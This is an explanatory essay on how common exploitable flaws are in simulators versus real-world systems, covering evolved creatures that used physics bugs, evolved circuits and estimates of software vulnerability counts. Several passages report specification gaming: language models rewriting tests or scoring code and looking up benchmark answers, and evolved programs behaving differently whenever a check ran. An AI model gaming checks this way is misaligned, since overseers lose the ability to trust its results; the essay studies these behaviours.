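# How common exploitable flaws are in real-world systems compared with simulators

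## What it means to compare flaws in simulators and in the world

A simulator is a program that imitates part of the world. Engineers use simulators to train and test other programs because crashing a simulated aircraft does no damage. In 1997 the software engineer Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly copies and varies the best-scoring candidates, to design a controller for the cable that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. Almost immediately the algorithm produced controllers that braked with enormous force, because the simulator scored their landings as perfectly gentle. TheFORCE value was too large for the computer to store, so it rolled over to zero.

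*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) includes Feldt's story among 32 surprises that researchers met while evolving programs. On a real deck, the same controller would wreck the aircraft. But real ships, banks and telephones also run on software that has bugs. The question is whether a capable agent, meaning a program that chooses actions to reach a goal, would find as many usable flaws in the world as such programs have found in simulators, given that people look for flaws in real systems and remove them.

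### Two opposed arguments

One reason to treat simulator exploits as a curiosity is that simulators give a search many chances to find errors that nobody has looked for. Researchers use physics simulations because they usually run much faster than real time, but the simulations rarely match the world exactly. Lehman and colleagues describe how evolution amplifies small errors in the simulated laws, often without the researcher knowing that the errors exist.

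In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) dispute the sceptical view that examples of AI exploiting simulator bugs are irrelevant to the real world, "where there are no simulator bugs". A game developer writing as CdrJameson defends a similar view in a comment on *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021), an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier. CdrJameson reports that developers already use AI to break their own games and that it is very good at finding holes in the rules, but calls it "sleight-of-hand" to generalise from games, which are formally defined mathematical systems, to the world. CdrJameson also writes that a developer can fix a game by adjusting its rules, and wishes good luck to anyone who tries that with the real world. If the world is harder to repair than a game, its flaws stay open to exploitation for longer, which counts against the sceptical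 view.

According to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, games mislead people about what AI can do in the world because an advantage in speed rarely matters outside constrained domains. This claim is about ability in general, but it is relevant to flaws that can be exploited only by trying many things quickly.

Sceptics can also point out that most clear cases of specification gaming arise in toy environments, as Hadshar (2023) found in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*. Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of a goal without the outcome its designer wanted, and using a simulator bug is one form of it. Hadshar does list cases from systems in use, including a health-screening program that predicted the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how ill they were. Because less money is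 spent on the care of Black patients, the program rated them as less sick than White patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. The harm arose because the program's makers chose a bad measure, not because the program searched for a flaw to exploit.

Krakovna and colleagues reply that the bug matters less than the designer's false assumption behind it. Trusting the simulated physics is the same mistake as setting a program to optimise real traffic and assuming that the routing infrastructure has no bugs or security holes. They add that the world is in one way more exposed than a sealed-off simulator, where an agent cannot alter the rule that scores it. In the world that rule sits in a computer or in people's heads, and an agent can potentially influence both. Because the traffic system is hypothetical, their reply gives a reason to expect exploits outside simulators but does not show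 how common they would be.

Schneier goes further and expects AI to find loopholes in tax codes and financial rules faster than institutions can respond. He concedes to the sceptics that most examples come from simulated environments because these have exact rules, a stated goal and clear feedback, and that ambiguity protects most other systems for now. But he argues that some important systems are not very ambiguous. A tax code, for example, takes inputs and returns an amount due, much as a program does. *Why AIs Will Become Hackers* (2022), a report of one of his talks, adds that AI might in time overcome ambiguity too. Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* describes two routes he foresees. A person may tell an AI to look for profitable loopholes, or an AI may find one unasked while doing an ordinary task. The second worries him more. He does not expect defenders to lose in the end,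 because legislators and software makers can use the same tools to find holes before they release anything. He sees the danger in the transition, when old rules and programs are still in force.

Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, an essay by the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, takes a middle position. Lambert argues that robots get feedback slowly, because physical motion is orders of magnitude slower than electronics, and that the gap between simulator and reality prevents some of the worst exploits. Email, banking and video recommendation have no such gap, because the program acts in the same digital system in which it learns. Lambert calls this condition "sim=real" and expects exploits there. A case from Lehman and colleagues fits this view. In an experiment on automatic program repair, an evolved program deleted the real files that held the correct answers,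 and the scoring test then gave full marks to every candidate.

Recent tests of language models narrow the dispute but don't settle it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that all the frontier models tested exploited their task specifications, across varied domains. Telling a model not to do so, or letting it give up on a task, reduced the behaviour substantially but did not end it. NIST, the US standards agency, describes similar findings by two outside evaluators, METR and Scale AI. METR saw models rewrite the tests or the scoring code. Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and their performance fell by about 15% when it blocked the site that hosted many of the benchmarks. So the models exploit flaws they can reach, including some in ordinary software and on the open internet. But evaluators set up these tasks, and no owner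 stood to lose money if a model succeeded.

The collections of exploits don't provide a rate either. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" and did not count the experiments in which evolution found no bug.

### Terms

A flaw is any property of a system that lets someone get a result its designers or owners meant to prevent. An exploit is a way of using a flaw to get such a result. In Feldt's simulator, the overflow was the flaw and the violent braking was the exploit.

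The definition depends on what the owners wanted, which can be hard to establish. One reader of Schneier's essay objected that the US tax code has no loopholes, because Congress put everything in it on purpose. Where that is true, a company that uses a provision as its sponsors hoped is not exploiting a flaw, however little tax it pays. The definition also excludes some well-known surprises. Adrian Thompson evolved the wiring of a real, reconfigurable chip until it could distinguish two signals. Lehman and colleagues recount that the finished circuit relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that one chip and on the temperature of the laboratory. Thompson had not set out to prevent this, so the peculiarities were not flaws by this definition. The experiment does show that a blind search can find and use unforeseen properties of physical hardware.

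A vulnerability is a flaw in software that affects security. A defender is anyone who finds or fixes flaws, or blocks or punishes their use, including programmers, tax inspectors and bank fraud teams. A patch is a change that removes a flaw.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch because the software's maker does not yet know of it, so an attacker can use it until someone discovers it. An n-day is a vulnerability that is public and patched, so an attacker can use it only against owners who have not yet installed the patch. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. A count of CVEs includes only the vulnerabilities that people have found and reported, which may be far fewer than the software contains.

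### Three meanings of density

Someone who calls the world more or less dense in flaws than a simulator may have any of three quantities in mind.

The stock of flaws is the number of flaws a system contains, often given per thousand lines of code. Nobody can measure it directly, and people disagree about whether searchers could ever find every flaw.

The search yield, the number of usable flaws a searcher finds per unit of effort, depends on the searcher as well as the system. In the Atari game *Q\*bert*, for example, a simple evolutionary method run by a team at the University of Freiburg found a sequence of moves after which the game stopped advancing and kept awarding points. The best score by such programs rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million. According to Lehman and colleagues, even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug after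 decades of play. The stock of flaws had not changed in that time, so the discovery reflects a new kind of searcher. The language-model tests also show this dependence. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, every model exploited its tasks more often overall at high reasoning effort than at low, though the effect varied between environments.

The chance of a way through is the probability that at least one usable flaw lets an attacker reach a particular goal. It depends on where the flaws are and which goal the attacker has.

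An invented example shows how much the three measures can differ. Suppose a studio runs an online game with 10,000 lines of code and 40 flaws, and a payroll company runs a program with 100,000 lines and 100 flaws. An attacker who wants money spends a week on each. The attacker finds 20 flaws in the game, but nearly all of them concern walls and jumps, and each has only a 1 in 100 chance of opening the shop where players spend real money. In the payroll program, they find 2 flaws, each with a 1 in 2 chance of leading to money because most of the code handles payments. If the flaws are independent and each works with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* flaws works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 18% for the game and 75% for the payroll program.

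| | Game | Payroll program |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in total | 40 | 100 |
| Flaws per thousand lines | 4 | 1 |
| Flaws found in a week | 20 | 2 |
| Chance of a way through to money | 18% | 75% |

The game has four times as many flaws per line and ten times the search yield, yet the payroll program is about four times as likely to lose money. Removing flaws also doesn't reduce the risk proportionally. If the payroll company removes half its flaws and the attacker then finds only one flaw in a week, down from two, the stock and the search yield both halve, but the chance of a way through falls only from 75% to 50%. The formula is a simplification because attackers can combine flaws that are useless alone, and one good defence, such as a limit on transfers, can block many flaws at once.

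Much of the disagreement about simulators comes from mixing these quantities. The sceptics' best evidence concerns search yield, which easy retries and exact scoring increase. Krakovna and colleagues argue from the stock of flaws, pointing out that real infrastructure contains bugs too. Both can be right, but neither claim establishes the chance of a way through, which someone worried about one particular disaster needs to know.

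### Features for comparing cases

No common unit covers a physics program, a tax code and a bank clerk. Six features of a system still allow a comparison:

- how many tries a searcher gets
- how clear the feedback is after each try
- what a failed try costs
- who repairs flaws
- how fast the repair comes
- whether using a flaw removes it

How many flaws a search finds depends on how many attempts it can make, how clear the feedback is, and how much harm a failed attempt does. Thompson's chip evolved over 5,000 generations entirely on physical hardware, where attempts were easy to make and repeat. Feedback is clearest when a program gets a score after every run. Schneier takes chess as the pure case, since its rules, objective and result are all exact. A fraudster whose message gets no answer learns much less, because the target may have seen through it or may never have read it. A failed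 run in a simulator wastes a little computing time, but experiments on real robots are expensive because they break robots, as Interconnects notes, and a failed attempt on a bank may alert the police.

Flaws are repaired only when people are able and willing to repair them. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and an evolutionary algorithm produced a solution with every atom at the same point in space. The physicists patched their model, but the next run broke a different physical law, and according to Lehman and colleagues, the physicists then ended the collaboration. Large software makers and banks have more reason to keep fixing flaws, but they also have to get each repair to everyone who needs it. Patch latency is the time between a flaw becoming known and its removal from systems in use. It can be very long in law. Schneier warns that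 tax codes can take years to update and that some loopholes are so entrenched that politics prevents their repair.

Some flaws remain exploitable however often they are used. The *Q\*bert* program could keep earning points by repeating its trick until the time limit. Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to recognise an emissions test and behave differently during it, and the cheat worked for years before anyone caught it. Other opportunities shrink as people take them. A trader who buys an underpriced share pushes its price up and leaves less profit for the next buyer.

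## Physics simulators and the bugs that evolved creatures used

Many of the best-known exploits come from physics simulators, which calculate how bodies move under forces. They use approximate laws of motion and advance time in small steps, so their results are always slightly wrong. Evolution can produce creatures whose whole strategy depends on one of these errors.

### Creatures, robots and aircraft

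In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures, made of connected blocks, to swim, walk and jump. A small neural network controlled the force at each joint, and evolution changed the body and the network together. According to Lehman and colleagues, some swimmers reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. Some jumpers knocked the corners of two of their own parts together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. Other creatures grew paddle-like limbs and moved by striking themselves, because the program handled the conservation of momentum wrongly. In reality, such a blow pushes the limb back as hard as it pushes the body forward, so the creature as a whole would not move. Sims's web page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, has a reel of "bloopers" that shows some of these behaviors.

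Nick Cheney's team had a related problem when it evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, the simulator took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, because it estimated that these bodies were more stable. Evolution reduced the bodies to a few cells, which made the steps so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed the cells back out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate quickly across the ground.

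NERO, a video game released in 2005, let players train robots that evolved during play. Players could put up walls to teach the robots to walk around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that carried them up the walls. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in Torque, NERO's game engine.

The flaw in Robert Feldt's aircraft-landing simulator was an overflow in a force calculation. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes a later experiment on the same task, in which the evolved program sets the brake pressure for each ten metres of cable. The simulator adds penalties if the aircraft stops in the wrong place, if the force on the cable exceeds 360 kilonewtons, if the pilot decelerates at more than 2.8 g, or if the force on the aircraft exceeds its structural limit. A force that overflows to zero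 avoids the penalties for excessive force. The task is hard without the overflow. In the 1998 experiment, the best of the 80 programs failed 392 of 10,000 test landings, and the worst failed 3,609. Near-perfect scores at the very start of a run were therefore suspicious. Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator.

Some creatures scored well without any false physics. Sims scored walkers by their average speed over ten simulated seconds, and evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jumped, so he measured how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Evolution produced long poles with heavy heads, which toppled and swung their feet into the air. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey describe rebuilding Sims's system in 1999 and 2000. Some of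 their creatures started folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which shifted their centre of mass and counted as travel. These flaws were in the scoring rules, so a more accurate simulator would not have removed them.

### How twitching creates energy

Sims's simulator at first used the Euler method to calculate its creatures' motion. At each step, the method calculates the next position and velocity by treating the current velocity and acceleration as constant for a short time. The acceleration of a swinging limb changes continuously, so every step introduces a small error.

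An oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, shows how these errors add up. Let x be its position, v its velocity and w its frequency in radians per second, where about 6.3 radians make one full swing. Its acceleration is −w²x. One Euler step gives:

new x = x + hv

new v = v − hw²x

The energy per unit of mass is E = ½(v² + w²x²). Putting the new values into this formula gives:

new E = ½[(v − hw²x)² + w²(x + hv)²] = (1 + w²h²)E

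The terms −2hw²xv and +2hw²xv cancel, leaving only positive squares. A real frictionless oscillator has constant energy, but the simulated one gains energy at every step.

The energy gain per step depends on wh, the angular frequency multiplied by the step size. When wh is 0.1, each step adds 1% and the energy doubles in about 70 steps; when it is 0.01, each step adds 0.01% and doubling takes about 6,900 steps. With a step of a hundredth of a second, the faster oscillator swings about 1.6 times a second and the slower one takes more than six seconds per swing. In a ten-second test, the slow oscillator gains about 10% in energy, while the fast one's energy grows about 21,000-fold if nothing limits it.

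If water drag slows the limb in proportion to its speed, the limb's acceleration becomes −w²x − cv, where c is the strength of the drag. The average energy factor per step is then 1 − ch + w²h², so the limb gains energy only if w²h is greater than c. If h is 0.01 seconds and c is 0.25 per second, the threshold for w is 5 radians per second. A limb that moves at 1 radian per second loses energy to the water, as a real one would. At 10 radians per second, the error adds four times as much energy as the drag removes.

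Selection favours fast twitching because a creature that twitches slightly faster than its rivals gets more free energy, swims farther and leaves more offspring. Each further increase in frequency adds more energy than the last, because the energy added per second grows with the square of the frequency. Small body parts help because they can move faster. In Sims's system, the strength of a joint grew with the cross-section of the parts it connected, while their mass grew with their volume. A part half as long, wide and thick has a quarter of the strength but only an eighth of the mass, so it can accelerate twice as fast.

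Sims's creatures were more complicated than weights on springs, so these numbers illustrate only the mechanism. Making the step ten times shorter cuts the energy error per second to a tenth but requires ten times as many steps. Sims's published system used a more accurate method that estimated its error and adjusted the step size.

### Why searches find so many of these flaws

Evolutionary algorithms get a very large number of tries in a simulator. Taylor and Massey typically tested 300 creatures in each generation for 50 to 100 generations, or 15,000 to 30,000 trials per run. A run took four to eight hours on one PC, which tested about one creature a second even though each trial simulated 10 to 50 seconds. Feldt ran his system 80 times, with 1,000 programs in each of 200 generations, and tested every program on 25 simulated aircraft, for a total of about 400 million landings in five days.

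The computer scores every trial exactly, so the algorithm can select for a very small gain. The simulator also repeats the same error every time, so a twitch that produces free energy in one generation does so again in the next, and evolution can refine it. A failed trial uses almost no computing time.

A search can turn up exploits repeatedly even if the simulator has few flaws. NERO's robots consistently evolved a wiggle that let them climb walls, and a single bug explained every case.

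### Repairs between runs and checks during them

Researchers do fix flaws in simulators. Sims repaired the flaws that his swimmers and jumpers had used, and later creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. Cheney's team increased the damping where bodies touched the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the program set its time step. The NERO team also closed its loophole, and the robots then walked around the walls.

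The researchers made their repairs between runs, and in most of these experiments nobody blocked exploits while the search was still going on. Sims's simulator kept rewarding the same twitch no matter how often it was repeated, whereas a bank's fraud team can freeze an account after one strange transfer.

Taylor and Massey built automatic checks into their evolution runs. Their physics engine could not cope with very large forces, and errors sometimes accumulated until a creature's parts flew off in random directions. Their program stopped any trial that produced too many engine warnings, and it also checked for impossible speeds. These checks caught creatures that broke the simulation, but a creature that gained a little free energy without causing a warning would have passed. Taylor and Massey also found weaknesses in other engines they tried, and concluded that an evolutionary algorithm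 would almost inevitably run into them.

Evolution can also get around a check meant to limit it. Lehman and colleagues recount that Charles Ofria wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system paused at every mutation, tested the mutant separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because Ofria had used the same inputs in every test and the programs had evolved to stop copying whenever those inputs appeared. When he varied the inputs, the programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so a mutant could pass the test by chance and still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking each line of descent and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors. Exploits can therefore be blocked during a run, but in this case only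 by measuring what the programs did outside the test.

Exploits can also help defenders. According to Lehman and colleagues, Feldt's aircraft experiment led him to propose using evolution to find software bugs, and his proposals became important early work in automated testing. Feldt warns that a simulator must be free of errors when engineers use it to evolve programs. Every candidate is tested in the same simulator, so one mistake there can affect all of them.

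### From simulators to real robots

A controller that depends on false physics should fail on a real machine. A twitching limb gains no energy from real water, and a robot that wiggles against a real wall stays on the floor. Roboticists call the general problem the reality gap. Adams (2006), in *Evolutionary, Developmental Neural Networks for Robust Robotic Control*, defines it as the difference in performance between a simulated robot and a real one with the same evolved controller. Adams writes that even very simple robots in artificial environments struggled to cross it.

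The gap between simulation and reality limits what a search can gain from simulator bugs, although someone who trusts the simulated score may still install a dangerous controller. It offers little protection against exploits that use real mechanics. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it could not open or close, expecting the arm to push a small box around clumsily. Instead, the search found a way to hit the box so that it forced the gripper's fingers apart and stuck between them, which let the arm carry it. This counts as an exploit because the researchers had meant to prevent it, but it needs only a fast sweep and a hard push.

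There is no gap between simulator and reality when the target is itself a program, a condition Nathan Lambert calls "sim=real". In 1997 students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an infinite board. One evolved player won many games by making a move very far away. Its opponents ran out of memory and crashed when they tried to expand their record of the board to include the move.

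Engineers can narrow the gap by making simulators more accurate. But as robots and their tasks become more complicated, accurate simulators take longer to build and run, which uses up the time that simulation was supposed to save. Engineers can also use real trials to choose among simulated strategies. Antoine Cully's team evolved a wide variety of gaits for a six-legged robot in a simulator. In one gait, the robot got around a requirement that no foot touch the ground by flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows. When the real robot was damaged, it used a short series of physical tests to find a gait that still worked, and recovered in under two minutes. Engineers can also use such tests to reject a gait that depends on a simulator bug, because the real robot will not move as predicted.

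### Searches on physical circuits

Adrian Thompson evolved his circuit on a real chip, without a simulator. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, he explains that he used 100 of the chip's configurable cells and that the two signals were tones of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second. The circuit had no clock, and each cell responded within a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times too fast to time the tones by itself. Many people thought the task was impossible.

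Each generation contained 50 circuits, and each test took five seconds, so the 5,000 generations needed about 250,000 trials and two to three weeks. Feldt ran far more trials in five days of simulation. But as in a simulator, a failed circuit did no damage, because no arrangement of the cells could harm the chip. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit produced a clean, steady output for each tone.

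Thompson then held the outputs of individual cells constant to see which ones mattered. Some cells had no wired path to the circuit's output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them constant, so they must have influenced their neighbours in some other way. The manufacturer had designed the cells as logic gates, which normally switch between 0 and 1, but each gate is made of transistors, whose behaviour is continuous. The evolved circuit used that continuous behaviour without breaking any physical law.

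Thompson also had to block a real exploit in the experiment. The score depended on the difference between a circuit's average output for the two tones. A circuit that only joined the input to the output should have scored zero, but the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to each tone, so these circuits earned a small score and evolution got stuck on them. Thompson removed their advantage by adjusting two constants in the scoring formula by less than 1% relative to each other. Real measuring equipment, like a simulator, can have small errors that a search can exploit.

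Paul Layzell saw a larger error of this sort when he tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady, repeating signal. Bird and Layzell report in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that he used ten transistors and a board of programmable switches, with a target of 25,000 cycles per second. A random circuit almost never oscillates, so Layzell also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise. Half of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

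Layzell wanted circuits that generated a signal, but some others scored well without producing a stable oscillation of their own. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were acting as radio receivers, picking up and amplifying signals from nearby computers. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. The signals stayed steady for the two thousandths of a second in which the equipment took its samples, long enough to earn a good score. The researchers discovered this only when they examined the output with an oscilloscope, which displays an electrical signal over time.

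Some circuits in Layzell's earlier experiments used the oscilloscope as a path to ground and stopped working when he unplugged it. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Bird and Layzell also describe the reality gap in reverse. One oscillator worked in hardware but not in a simulation that included all the stray electrical effects the researchers expected.

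"The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors" argues that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio. A programmer has to decide in advance which parts of the surroundings can affect a simulated circuit, and nobody would have included the neighbouring computers or the soldering iron. A search in the real world has more to work with than one in a simulator, because it can use every physical effect in the room, whether or not anyone has thought of it. But it gets no free energy. An evolved radio still draws power from its supply and needs a real signal to receive.

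Such exploits may also work only where they evolved. When Layzell replaced the transistors in a typical evolved oscillator with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30%. Some surprising results on hardware are less fragile. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers on small physical robots that had to drive towards a light. Many of the robots spun their way there, though the researchers had expected them to steer smoothly. According to Lehman and colleagues, spinning worked better than the standard method at high motor speeds and was less affected by differences between individual robots.

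## Estimates of how many vulnerabilities software contains

Karl Sims's repairs forced his creatures to obey the laws of physics. Whether repairs work as well on an operating system or a bank's website depends on how many other vulnerabilities remain. In 2014 Bruce Schneier asked in *The Atlantic*, "Are vulnerabilities in software dense or sparse?" The security researcher Dan Geer (2015) explained in *The Undiscovered* that if a program contains six vulnerabilities, fixing one removes a sixth of them, but if it contains 6,000, fixing one has no detectable effect and finding it was wasted effort. In the second case, the program's maker might do better to skip patches and release new versions so quickly that attackers face a moving target.

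The size of the stock also affects how often two searchers find the same vulnerability. In 2004 the security engineer Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, compared the cost of publishing a vulnerability with the cost of keeping quiet about it. Publishing it along with a patch tells attackers where to look, and they can break into any machine whose owner is slow to install the patch. Call the cost of these break-ins U. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the vulnerability independently. The attacker can then use it in secret, at a further cost V, until someone notices and the public phase begins anyway. If p is the chance that an attacker finds it, publishing is cheaper only when:

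p(U + V) > U

If secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as public ones, publishing a vulnerability reduces expected damage only when the chance that someone else would find it is above 80%. In a program with thousands of vulnerabilities, that chance is probably far lower for any one of them. But Rescorla assumes that searchers are equally likely to find any remaining vulnerability next. If they tend to find the same easy ones first, the chance of rediscovery rises, and publishing can reduce expected damage even when the program has many vulnerabilities. The calculation also leaves out any pressure that publication puts on software makers to write better code.

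### A rate per thousand lines

The simplest way to estimate how many vulnerabilities a program contains is to multiply its length by a typical rate. An old rule of thumb is that every thousand lines of code contain 25 to 50 bugs of all kinds, most of which have nothing to do with security. Chris Wysopal has said that Veracode, a company that checks other companies' code, finds about 0.1 vulnerabilities per thousand lines. If the same code has 40 bugs per thousand lines, one bug in 400 is a vulnerability. At Veracode's rate, the 150 million lines of code in a 2016 Ford pickup truck would contain 15,000 vulnerabilities.

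This method makes the doubtful assumptions that different programs have similar rates and that everyone counts the same thing. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. Across eight releases, they found no significant correlation between the amount of new or altered code and the number of vulnerabilities reported in that code within four years, although eight releases are too few to rule one out. Over the whole study, the rate varied from zero to 0.033 vulnerabilities per thousand lines. It was highest in a release that added security features, which may have led more people to look for vulnerabilities.

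Differences in counting can be much larger. A reader of security researcher Robert Graham's blog, Errata Security, cited an Air Force scan of three million lines of proprietary code that flagged one "critical vulnerability" per 70 lines.

| What people counted | Per thousand lines | Per million lines |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs of all kinds, by rule of thumb | 25 to 50 | 25,000 to 50,000 |
| "Critical" vulnerabilities in the Air Force scan | 14 | 14,000 |
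| Vulnerabilities that Veracode finds | 0.1 | 100 |
| Vulnerabilities reported in OpenBSD over 7.5 years | 0.0066 | 7 |

The Air Force rate is about 2,000 times the OpenBSD rate. OpenBSD's developers may well write better code, but the Air Force figure also comes from a scan, which flags everything that looks dangerous, while the OpenBSD figure includes only what somebody found and reported.

### Two searches of the same program

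Geer takes another method from biologists who count frogs in a pond. The biologists catch frogs for a fixed time and remove them, then return later and hunt for the same length of time. Suppose the pond holds N frogs at first and each hunt catches the same fraction p of the frogs present. The first catch is n₁ = pN and the second is n₂ = p(N − n₁). Dividing the second equation by the first eliminates p and gives:

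N = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

In Geer's example, hunters catch 78 frogs from a pond and then 57 more. The estimated original population is 78² / (78 − 57), or about 290 frogs, of which about 155 remain. The same method can be applied to software by counting the patches issued in two equal periods, since each patch removes a vulnerability. Geer suggests that a steady flow of patches would indicate that vulnerabilities are too numerous for patching to make a difference.

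The removal method assumes that only the hunts change the population and that the hunters catch a constant fraction each time. Software rarely meets either condition, because programmers add code and searchers get better tools. One patch may also fix several vulnerabilities. Small changes in the second catch have large effects on the estimate. If the hunters had caught 70 frogs the second time instead of 57, the estimate would have been about 760, and two equal catches would have given no finite estimate.

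A related method, capture-recapture, estimates the total number of vulnerabilities from the overlap between two independent searches. If one team finds 41 vulnerabilities, another finds 62, and six are on both lists, the estimate is 41 × 62 / 6, or about 424. Geer proposes hiring at least three teams to attack the same program separately. But some vulnerabilities are much easier to find than others, so the teams' lists will share the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

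In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) rejects applying the method to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and looks for crashes. The reasons are that it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and that the searches are not statistically independent.

### The trend in discoveries

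A longer record of discoveries allows a third estimate. If a release has a fixed stock and people keep removing vulnerabilities from it, new ones should become harder to find. In the simplest model that Rescorla uses, the expected number of discoveries per month after t months is:

A e^(−t/θ)

Here A is the rate at the start, and a larger θ means a slower decline. All the discoveries add up to Aθ. If searchers start by finding five vulnerabilities a month and θ is 20 months, the release began with 100 vulnerabilities, and about 37 remain after 20 months. If the rate does not fall, the model sets no limit on the total.

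The model assumes that people search equally hard throughout, that patches introduce no new vulnerabilities, that every vulnerability is equally easy to find, and that searchers will eventually find them all.

Rescorla tested for a decline in the rate of vulnerability discovery in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and RedHat Linux 7.0, each of which had between 39 and 111 known vulnerabilities. None showed a significant decline. The Windows NT data were too irregular for the calculation to work, and for FreeBSD and RedHat the standard error was almost as large as the estimate of θ. Rescorla then grouped vulnerabilities by the year in which they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and found a significant decline in discoveries only for the 1999 group. The stocks of undiscovered vulnerabilities may still have been shrinking, because a test based on as few as 39 discoveries over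 three years could easily miss a real decline.

Ozment and Schechter found that reports of older vulnerabilities in OpenBSD declined over time. They chose OpenBSD because, if even its careful developers were not depleting their stock of vulnerabilities, less careful ones presumably weren't either. They checked old versions of the source code to find when each vulnerability first appeared. Over seven and a half years, people reported 140 vulnerabilities, 87 of which were already in the first release studied. Reports of these original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

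Ozment and Schechter tried seven models, and only one fitted the data acceptably. It implies that 67.6% of the original vulnerabilities had been found, which would leave about 42. Geer's removal formula gives a similar answer. With catches of 58 and 28, it estimates about 112 original vulnerabilities, with about 26 remaining. But catches of 44 and 38 are also within the study's 95% confidence ranges, and they would imply more than 320 original vulnerabilities. The evidence for the decline is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how many vulnerabilities remained. The decline was also slow, since half of the original vulnerabilities that people reported had survived for at least 2.6 years after the release.

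The study did not measure how many people were searching for vulnerabilities or how skilled they were, so part of the decline could be due to a loss of interest. Ozment and Schechter also combined closely related reports into one, which they say may exaggerate the decline.

They criticise Rescorla's data because the database he used often omitted old versions of a program, which made vulnerabilities look younger than they were. Rescorla had noticed this problem and argued that it would make the stock of vulnerabilities appear to shrink faster. If he was right, the omissions do not explain why he found so little decline, though random errors in the dates could have hidden one. The results may differ simply because OpenBSD's developers worked unusually hard to remove vulnerabilities.

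Graham's answer to Schneier allows for both results: "vulns are sparse, but code is dense". He argues that researchers have made real progress on heavily studied programs such as Google's Chrome browser and OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic. Elsewhere, he argues, programmers add vulnerabilities faster than anyone removes them, so fixing an obscure internet-connected gadget barely changes the world's total. Graham supports this judgement with prices rather than a count. A working attack on an iPhone could earn its finder $1 million, whereas 15 years earlier Windows vulnerabilities "fell out of trees". Because prices reflect how hard vulnerabilities are to find, this evidence is more about how many a search finds than how many exist.

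If Graham is right, an attacker who can use any badly maintained device has far more options than one who must get through a particular well-studied program. His evidence and both studies mainly concern searches by people. Stronger AI models have since searched Firefox and curl repeatedly, which is a harder test.

### Arguments that the supply is unlimited

Some researchers have tried to settle the question with mathematics. Spring starts from the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. It follows that no procedure can mark every state of every program as secure or insecure, because it would have to know whether the list of states ever ends, which is the same as knowing whether the program stops.

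Real computers have limited memory, but Spring argues that their programs still have too many possible states to search. For a program that can use 3.5 gigabytes of a phone's memory, the number of possible states has more than eight billion digits. Cryptographers already consider it infeasible to search through 10⁷⁷ possibilities, a number with 78 digits. Spring adds that a network connection gives a program endless new input, much like the unlimited memory of a Turing machine. The paper concludes that people should expect every modern system to contain more undiscovered vulnerabilities.

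The argument shows that nobody has a general method for listing every vulnerability, and that nobody can check a large program one state at a time. It does not establish how many vulnerabilities a program has, because a program with none and a program with thousands can have equally many states. Spring also gives an example in which a short logical statement covers all of the roughly 2⁸¹⁹² states that a loop can create in a kilobyte of memory. The argument does give planners a good reason not to assume that the last vulnerability is gone. Spring therefore recommends distributing patches quickly and building systems that can withstand a successful attack.

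In *Vulnerability Abundance*, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) prove that a program they wrote has infinitely many vulnerabilities. The 622-line program, called the Vulnerability Factory, starts with 11 deliberate vulnerabilities, and each run writes a new module with five more. After k runs there are 11 + 5k vulnerabilities, which is 61 after ten runs and 5,011 after a thousand. The total grows without limit if the runs continue forever.

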